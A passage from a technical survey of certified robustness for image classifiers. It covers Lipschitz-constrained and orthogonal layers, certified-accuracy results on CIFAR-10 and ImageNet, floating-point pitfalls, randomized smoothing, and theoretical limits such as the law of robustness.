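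W is orthogonal for every θ. Since Aᵀ = −A, transposing W gives (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and the factors in the product WᵀW cancel. Training can therefore adjust θ freely, and the developer can compute W once afterward and store it. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform can't produce every orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, it can't produce the half turn or any reflection. The matrix exponential of A, another common choice, can produce the half turn but no reflections.

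Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights (the kernel) at every position in an image, are harder because an orthogonal kernel doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. Some methods approximate the right operation with a few terms of a series or a few rounds of an iteration. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, report that such approximations can produce layers that aren't orthogonal, which invalidates the certificates. Their own layer uses an exact formula,

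W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses the directions in V and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), which is a reflection. For convolutions, they apply the formula separately to each spatial frequency of the image.

The third remedy changes the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes the part of each step that would break orthogonality and multiplies the current matrix by the matrix exponential of the remainder, A. In two dimensions, this turns the current rotation slightly further. Matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but the steps are small enough for I + A + A²/2 to be a good approximation. With a turn of 0.03 radians, this approximation lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million, which would add up to 1% over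 100,000 steps. The method therefore replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

LipNeXt uses no convolutions. It also has no attention layers, since these have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, it shifts some of the numbers at each position one place up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues argue that, on a single channel of numbers, the only convolutions that preserve all lengths are shifts, with or without a change of sign. This is true of small kernels, but their proof has a gap, because the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths on a row of three pixels that wraps around. Without the shifts, LipNeXt's accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

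### From valid certificates to useful ones

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can still have a small certified radius. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its product bound makes the network 1-Lipschitz but shrinks the margins by the same factor. For AlexNet, whose bound is about 790,000, a margin of 10 shrinks to about 0.00001, and the certified radius is even smaller.

A network that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm needs a margin, the gap between its two highest scores, of at least √2 · ε to certify a prediction within radius ε. If it gives a photograph scores of 1.42 for cat, 0.92 for dog and 0.30 for horse, the margin is 0.50 and the certified radius is 0.50/√2, or about 0.354. Researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424). This photograph counts as certified at the first two but not the third.

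A radius of 36/255 is small. It allows an attacker to change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each.

Ordinary training does little to produce the necessary margins, because the cross-entropy loss is already close to zero once the margin is five times the temperature, the number by which the scores are divided before the loss is calculated. If the temperature is 0.02, an image with a margin of 0.1 has a loss of only 0.007, although its certified radius is just 0.07. Dividing the scores by 0.02 is the same as multiplying them by 50, so training at this temperature is equivalent to training with a limit of L = 50. For this reason, Chiron and colleagues treat the temperature and the limit on L as the same setting.

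One solution is to subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training. With an offset of 0.2, roughly the margin needed to certify 36/255, the loss on the same image rises from 0.007 to 5.0. It falls back to 0.007 only when the margin reaches 0.3. A hinge loss uses the required margin more directly. It equals the image's shortfall from that margin, or zero if the image meets it.

GloRo (Leino et al., 2021) turns the target into an extra class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus the required margin. For the cat photograph at 36/255, that is 0.92 + 0.20 = 1.12, so "cat" still has the highest score and the image has a certificate. At 108/255, the extra class has the highest score, 1.52, so the image has no certificate. Training the network to avoid predicting the extra class therefore trains it to produce certificates.

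A large radius for one image can limit the radius for another. If a cat photo and a dog photo are a distance of 1 apart, and the network classifies both correctly, their certified radii can't add up to more than 1, because the network gives each input only one label. Lai and colleagues prove that a network with limited flexibility can't achieve large margins on every training image. Their loss therefore gives less weight to images whose margins are already large, so that training concentrates on the rest.

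Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image, and the results show the combined effect of the constraint and the loss. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

### Certified accuracy since 2021

Hu and colleagues collected the certified robust accuracies of a series of networks on CIFAR-10.

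| Year | Network | Parameters | Accuracy on original images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| 2021 | SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| 2022 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| 2023 | SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
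| 2025 | BRONet (Lai and colleagues) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

Between 2021 and 2026, certified accuracy at the smallest radius rose by about 12 percentage points. At the largest radius, AOL's 2022 result is still the best in the table, but AOL classifies far fewer of the original images correctly. A network's ranking therefore depends partly on the margin its designers aimed for.

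Extra training images improved certified accuracy more than any single design change. Adding images from a generative model raised the certified accuracy of a network with Lai and colleagues' layers to 78.3% at 36/255 and 54.5% at 108/255. A LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reached 81.7% and 55.8%, with 92.7% accuracy on the original images. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

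*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) later extended certification to deeper networks and to ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes and larger photographs.

| Images | Radius | Network | Generated images in training | Parameters | Accuracy on original images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | BRONet | no | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% |
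| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | no | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | yes | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet | no | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet | yes | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | no | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | no | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt is a clear advance at a radius of 1, where the best earlier Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues list had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. At 36/255, it beats BRONet by 3.6 points if neither network uses generated images. But BRONet with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The two LipNeXt results on ImageNet come from separately trained networks, and the one trained for a radius of 1 is 16 points less accurate on the original images.

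LipNeXt's main practical advantage is that it trains quickly for its size. On the same hardware, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy kept rising as Hu and colleagues widened the layers, but levelled off at a depth of between 64 and 128 layers.

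### The gap to adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks have no such certificates, so the fairest comparison tests both kinds of network with the same attack. In Chiron and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, under an attack that could change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, the adversarially trained network was 61.9% accurate and the best constrained network 53.0%. Loose certification can't explain any of this gap, because neither figure depends on a certificate. The constrained network is either less robust or easier for this attack to fool.

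Loose certification adds to the gap when the comparison uses certified accuracy instead. Chiron and colleagues report certified accuracy only at 36/255, where their best constrained network reaches 63.1%, so this figure can't be compared directly with the attack results at 0.5. As a rough estimate, AOL's certified accuracy falls by about 7.5 points for each additional 36/255, which would put it at about 45% at a radius of 0.5, 17 points below the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. If 9 of those points reflect the difference that remains under attack, about 8 are left for loose certificates and for attacks that miss some adversarial perturbations. Because this estimate combines networks of different designs and sizes, it only suggests that loose certification accounts for roughly half of the gap.

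Certified accuracy depends strongly on L, the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. In Chiron and colleagues' networks, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 62.1% with a limit of 4, 30.8% with a limit of 32, and below 1% with a limit of 128. At 128, the certificates missed most of the network's robustness.

### Rounding errors

All these certificates are proved for real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that runs on a computer has no Lipschitz constant.

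In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for pairs of inputs that disprove certificates from a checker that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Murray used the three image classifiers on which the checker's developers had tested it, running them in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual default. The search found counterexamples for all three, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii researchers normally use, Murray found no counterexample among the certified test images, because the rounding errors were much smaller than the spare margin.

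An attacker who can alter the weights can remove this protection. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then changed the output layer to subtract the effect. With real numbers the two changes cancel almost exactly, and neither affects the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit floating-point numbers close to a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.28 and then subtracting it leaves 0.25. The altered classifier still got 98.33% of the test images right, and the checker certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that radius that the classifier put in a different class. The same method disproved 2.5% of the certificates for a classifier of clothing images and 7.9% for one trained on CIFAR-10. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples.

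Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds an allowance for rounding. If L bounds how fast the predicted class's lead over another class can shrink, the lead at the input must exceed L · ε plus the most that rounding could change the lead anywhere within ε of the input. The new check takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that the search had disproved. On ordinarily trained networks, it certified nearly as many images as the old check, except on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the certificates lost there.

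The certifying program can also contain errors. For example, a program that stops power iteration too early underestimates L and therefore overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which such flaws led the original GloRo program to certify 98.42% of digit images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) removes this kind of flaw by proving the certifier's code correct, but it leaves some floating-point issues open. Murray's altered networks rely on rounding in the classifier itself.

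General-purpose software verification tools aren't yet a substitute. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on 912 small tasks, including 108 with Lipschitz-bounded networks. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the tasks and wrong ones on 3%. One task concerns the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 higher.

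LipNeXt's training uses a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process, not just in the final check.

### Refusing inputs with small margins

A Lipschitz bound L can also help detect attacks. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by at most ε to an image x̂, and the classifier's answer changes. The margin at x̂ is then at most √2 · L · ε. If it were larger, the certified ball around x̂ would contain x, and the two images would get the same answer. A system that refuses every input with a margin at or below this threshold therefore stops every such attack.

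If L is a valid global Lipschitz constant, this test is the same as certification at radius ε, so the system also rejects every unaltered image that has no certificate. With the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network, it would reject up to 26.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255. With an ordinary network, it would reject almost all of them, because the known bound on L is very large.

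*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the method usable on existing classifiers by replacing the global bound with a local estimate. The simpler of its two detectors slightly changes each incoming image and estimates L from the resulting change in the margin. The second also compares the margin with a typical local value. Neither requires retraining, and on ImageNet they ran 9 to 20 times faster than randomized smoothing, which needs many noisy copies of each input.

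The guarantee now holds only where the estimate is large enough. In tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the detectors rejected every successful attack, but Zhang and colleagues could certify only 62–82% of these rejections. A more cautious estimate raised the certified share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but it also slowed the detector and made it reject more unaltered images.

High detection rates are useful only if false alarms are rare, because a method that refuses every image also stops every attack. For changes of size up to 0.5, one detection method refused 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training of the classifier cut this to 32.2%, with at least 99% of attacks still detected, because it increased the margins on unaltered images. On an ImageNet classifier with changes of size up to 0.1, the method detected all the attacks and refused 3.6% of unaltered images,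 whereas the strongest rival detected 89.5% and refused 11.2%. The threshold is proportional to ε, so fewer unaltered images fall below it when the changes are smaller.

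## Smoothing a classifier by averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing makes any classifier smooth without changing or reading its weights. To classify an image, a program adds random noise to each of many copies, runs the network on every copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Even if the network is extremely steep, the vote changes slowly as the image changes, because two similar images produce almost the same collection of noisy copies.

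Lecuyer and colleagues proposed this as a provable defence and used it to train the first ImageNet classifier with certified robustness. Their proof used differential privacy, a theory of how much a published statistic can reveal about one person's data, and gave smaller radii than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

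### Why averaging limits the slope

The program adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input x. Let p(x) be a class's vote share at x, the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of x to that class. The network's output jumps at its decision boundary, but p(x) changes gradually because it averages over the noisy copies. When x moves slightly, the copies move with it, and only the few that cross the boundary are classified differently.

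The simplest case is a flat boundary with x at a distance a from it, on the side where the network votes for the class. A copy gets a different answer only if its noise carries it more than a toward the boundary, so

p = Φ(a/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Inverting this gives a = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). If x moves straight toward the boundary, a shrinks by exactly the distance moved, so Φ⁻¹(p) falls at a rate of 1/σ.

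*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that no boundary makes Φ⁻¹(p(x)) change faster than a flat one does. When x moves a tiny step in some direction, the vote share rises fastest if the copies that vote for the class are the ones lying farthest in that direction, which are the copies on one side of a flat boundary. Any other arrangement with the same vote share replaces some of them with copies that lie less far in that direction, which reduces the slope. For every network, therefore, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the Euclidean norm.

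A class wins as long as its share is above one half, which means as long as Φ⁻¹(p) is above zero. The certified radius is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the margin and 1/σ as the constant:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the copies "cat", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. The formula still holds if p is only a lower bound on the winner's share. A tester who also has an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's share can use the larger radius (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If the classifier labels 5% of the copies "dog" and 5% "horse", this larger radius is 0.73.

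The vote share also has a Lipschitz constant, about 0.4/σ, but using it directly gives smaller radii. The table compares the radii from both methods for σ = 0.5.

| Vote share | Radius from the slope of p | Radius from the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.63 | 1.55 |

A nearly unanimous vote can change only very slowly at first as the input moves, because almost the whole cloud is on one side of the boundary. The constant 0.4/σ does not reflect this because it is the maximum rate of change, which occurs when the vote is tied.

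Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a radius larger than R from the vote shares alone, because the network might have a flat boundary. In that case, smoothing leaves every decision unchanged, and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network. It covers networks with attention layers and networks with staircase-shaped scores, for which CLEVER gives wrong estimates, because it uses the network's answers rather than its slopes. But the certificate applies to the vote, not the original network, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to run the vote in deployment.

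### How many noisy copies a certificate needs

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so a tester estimates it by running the network on noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on that class's share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If the bound is above one half, it goes into the formula for R. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

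Each certificate thus comes from a random test that estimates the vote at one input. The known slope extends the result to a ball around that input. The test needs no oracle because it only counts how many noisy copies get the same class.

The best possible result is that all n copies agree. The calculation is then the one for failure-free testing. If α is the allowed probability of error, the tester can claim only that p is at least α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed

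σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, the lower bound on p is at most 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ. This limit applies even to a network that gives the same answer to every input, whose true radius is infinite.

The next table shows how many copies must all receive the same label to certify larger multiples of σ. The times are based on the speed Cohen and colleagues measured on one graphics card, 110 seconds for 100,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph.

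| Radius | Copies needed | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 40 | 0.04 seconds |
| 2σ | 300 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3σ | 5,100 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | 24 million | 7 hours |
| 6σ | 7 billion | 89 days |

The probability that a normally distributed number exceeds k standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−k²/2), so the number of copies needed grows roughly like e^(k²/2), which is faster than exponential growth. Going from 3σ to 4σ takes 43 times as many copies, and from 5σ to 6σ takes 290 times as many.

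Classifying an image takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph and got 65% right. It abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close to call, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can make the classifier abstain by using a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can't change the winning class but can bring the vote close to a tie.

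### Reducing the number of copies

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, show how much smaller the certificates become with fewer noisy copies, so the 100× reduction in the title does not leave the certificates unchanged. The uncertainty in the vote share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of copies. From this they derive that the average radius is about 1 − 1.64z/√n times its value with unlimited copies, where z is about 3.3 for α = 0.1%. They then measured the average radius for Cohen and colleagues' networks, with the following results for σ = 1.

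| Copies | Average radius, CIFAR-10 | Average radius, ImageNet | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 3.2 |

Using a tenth as many copies reduced the average radius by 13% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on ImageNet, and using a hundredth as many reduced it by about half on both. This trade-off suits a tester who needs only a small radius. With σ = 0.5, for example, 19 copies that all agree are enough to certify a radius of 0.25. Seferis and colleagues consider a tester who must certify many inputs across an operational design domain and repeat the work after every update of the network. Certifying one input in each of the 76,416 VerticalCAS cells would take 7.6 billion runs at 100,000 copies per input, but 7.6 million at 100. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) refines these formulas and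 extends them to models that process images and text together.

A tester can use fewer noisy copies by stopping early, with almost no loss of certified radius. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the tester fixes the number of copies in advance. A tester who keeps checking and stops when the result looks favourable will be wrong more often than the stated 0.1%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) replaces the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with the stated probability. The tester can then stop after ten copies if they show that the input can't be certified, or continue past 100,000 if the result is still unclear.

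Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, tested this method on ImageNet. It took 24.9 seconds per photograph, compared with 123.5 for the standard procedure, and certified 45.6% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 45.4%.

Lin and colleagues' own method is faster still, at 10.8 seconds, but its results are not certificates for the vote. It runs the network once, treats it as linear around the image, and calculates how noise would then spread the scores. It fits a probability distribution to the result and draws its 100,000 samples from that distribution instead of from the network, but the theorem applies only to the network's real votes. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, this gave a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius zero, compared with 8.4% when Lin and colleagues ran the same kind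 of network on real noisy copies. The fitted distribution is evidently very different from that of the real votes.

*RRISE* (2026) also avoids the noisy copies by training a second model to predict the radius in one pass. Such a prediction could help a tester decide which inputs are worth the full procedure. Speed matters most on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the full procedure took Lin and colleagues more than 11 minutes for one CIFAR-10 image, even with a compact network.

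### Certified accuracy since 2019

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a Euclidean size of about 194, roughly 100 times the largest radius certifiable from 100,000 noisy copies. An ordinary network is not trained on such noisy images and usually misclassifies them. In Lin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius zero was 0.4% for a network trained on clean photographs and 56.5% for one trained on noisy ones.

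Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training that attacked the vote instead of the network. At each step they estimated the slope of the average output from a few noisy copies, moved the image in the direction that most increased the error, and trained the network on noisy versions of the altered image. Attacking the network alone gave noticeably worse certificates. On ImageNet, their method raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2.

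Another approach removes the noise before classifying the image. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to predict the noise in an image. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used one to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies, because the diffusion model and the classifier together form a single classifier. The method first scales the copy to match the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level corresponds to σ, then subtracts the predicted noise in one step. Removing the noise gradually takes longer, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that the extra steps add randomness.

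The predicted noise is never exactly right, so the cleaned image differs from the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that caused especially damaging errors and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The two middle rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues' own tests of the earlier method.

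| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion model, unchanged classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion model, classifier fine-tuned on cleaned images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Diffusion model, classifier fine-tuned on damaging errors (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

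The improvement since 2019 is large, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so each of their figures has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points and the differences between the last two rows are uncertain. Part of the improvement comes from better classifiers. Even the 2019 result at a radius of 1 is well above the 22.4% of LipNeXt, the best 1-Lipschitz network, although LipNeXt needs only one pass per photograph.

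On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Salman and colleagues (2019) | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| Salman and colleagues, with additional training images | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 70% | 63% | 55% | 47% |

Lin and colleagues list a much higher figure, 74% at a radius of 1, for UCAN, a 2025 method that uses asymmetric noise. If the noise is stronger in some coordinates than in others, the certified region is an ellipsoid rather than a ball, so that figure may not be comparable with the other figures.

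### Accuracy and confidence

Adding more noise hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier got 67% of unaltered photographs right with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius can't exceed 3.8σ, so the largest possible radii at these settings are 0.95, 1.9 and 3.8. A tester who wants a radius of 3 needs a σ of at least 0.79, which lowers accuracy across all photographs, including those that need no protection. Diffusion models reduce this loss of accuracy but don't eliminate it. Using them, Hedayatnia and colleagues got 79% of unaltered photographs right at their lower noise level and 68% at their higher one.

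The certificates can also be wrong. With α = 0.1%, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates may be false on average, because an unlucky draw of noise made the vote look more decisive than it is. Hu and colleagues argue that this rules out smoothing for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees, which is correct where the guarantee really must be absolute. They also argue that lowering the error rate takes significantly more copies. This objection is weaker, because when all the copies agree, the number needed is proportional to ln(1/α), so reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. If the number of copies stays at 100,000, the same reduction lowers the ceiling from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

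### Why the guarantee shrinks in the maximum norm

A certificate from Gaussian noise covers a Euclidean ball of radius R. In d coordinates, a change of size ε in the maximum norm can have a Euclidean size of up to ε√d, so the certified radius in the maximum norm is only R/√d. Cohen and colleagues prove that the region certified by the vote shares is exactly the Euclidean ball, so no conversion gives a larger radius for Gaussian noise. The table shows this conversion for R = 1.9, the largest radius available with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies.

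| Images | Coordinates | Radius in the maximum norm | In brightness steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.068 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.034 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.005 | 1.3 |

The usual attack size for CIFAR-10 in this norm is 0.031, and covering it requires a certified Euclidean radius of about 1.72. Salman and colleagues certify 25% of the images at a radius of 1.75 with their best networks. For an attack of the same size on ImageNet, the radius would have to be 12. That would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, while pixel brightness ranges only from 0 to 1.

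Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Suppose the noise is independent in each pixel with standard deviation s, whatever its distribution, and an attacker brightens every pixel by ε. If ε is much smaller than s, nobody can detect the change from a single pixel. But averaging over all d pixels shrinks the noise to s/√d and leaves the change at ε. Once ε is several times s/√d, you can almost always tell from the average brightness which image a noisy copy came from. A network could then classify nearly all copies of the original as "cat" and nearly all copies of the altered image as "dog". A tester who knows only how the network classifies copies of the original can't rule this out. To certify robustness to changes of ε per pixel, s must therefore be at least roughly proportional to ε√d.

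Correlated noise could hide this attack. For example, adding the same random number to every pixel hides a uniform brightening, but it doesn't hide a checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels, and the attacker can choose among 2^d such patterns of signs. In 2020, Blum and colleagues proved that any noise distribution that protects every possible network in the maximum norm must have a standard deviation of order ε√d in almost every pixel. Kumar and colleagues and Greg Yang's group published related limits the same year. Zhang and colleagues report that Yang's group obtained the best certified results in the maximum norm simply by converting Euclidean certificates from Gaussian noise.

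These limits apply to certificates that use only the votes. A tester who also knows something about the network's structure may be able to certify more.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise, so its radius in the maximum norm need not shrink. Suppose an image of 56 by 56 pixels is enlarged to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel in a 4-by-4 block. Averaging each block cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large with no loss of accuracy. The Euclidean radius and √d both quadruple, so the radius in the maximum norm stays the same. It shrinks only if the classifier needs the fine detail in the extra pixels, because σ then can't grow in proportion.

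## Limits on how smooth an accurate classifier can be

More noise makes randomized smoothing less accurate, and a tighter limit on L makes a 1-Lipschitz network less accurate. Better methods have reduced both losses in accuracy, but every method is still limited by the distances between classes, the noise in the labels, the number of dimensions, and the kinds of change an attacker can make.

### Classes that lie close together

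If a classifier correctly labels two images of different classes, the radii within which it is robust around them can't add up to more than the distance between the images. In the maximum norm, the two closest training images of different handwritten digits are 0.737 apart, so no classifier can label both correctly and be robust to changes of 0.37 at both. This limit applies only to that pair, and images farther from other classes can have larger radii. The usual attack size of 0.1 is far below the limit.

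Tsipras and colleagues described a task with an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the strong feature matches the class 95% of the time, and that each of 10,000 weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

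An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, but can't reverse the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with error rate δ on unaltered inputs is right at most δ · q/(1 − q) of the time under this attack, where q is the reliability of the strong feature. Here the bound is 0.13% × 19, or about 2.6%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by about five percentage points, whatever the training method.

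In this task the classes overlap once the attacker has moved them. Measured distances between image classes suggest that the classes in standard image datasets do not overlap at the usual attack sizes. A trade-off can still arise there because the training set is too small. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues for a mixture of Gaussian distributions. When attacks are measured in the maximum norm, learning a robust classifier can take more examples than learning an accurate one by a factor of order √d, where d is the number of values in an input. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

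### The law of robustness

Large training sets contain wrong labels. Wu and colleagues quote an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in the most cited datasets are wrong. A network that fits these wrong labels has to change its scores between a mislabelled image and its correctly labelled neighbours. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that a network with few parameters can do this only with a large Lipschitz constant.

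Suppose a network has p adjustable parameters and n training examples, each with d coordinates. The inputs have a typical length of about 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the smallest average squared error that any predictor can achieve on new data. With high probability over the training data, every network of this kind whose average squared training error is at most σ² − ε has

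L ≥ ε · √(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. A network can get below the noise level only by memorizing some of the noise. Dirksen and colleagues describe the law as requiring an exact fit, but the theorem covers any fit below the noise level.

The law assumes that the parameters aren't astronomically large and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. In symbols, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

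P(|f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · e^(−d·t²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant of the distribution. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and so do suitably scaled Gaussian points.

The proof is easiest to follow when each label is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. The mean of any fixed function f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so f can output that label on only a small share of inputs. If d is 784 and c is 1, this share is at most 4% when L is 10 and three in ten million when L is 5. About half of the n examples have that label, and f has to output it on all of them to fit the data. The probability of this is roughly e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

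When p parameters are rounded to a sensible precision, training can choose among only about e^p different functions. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

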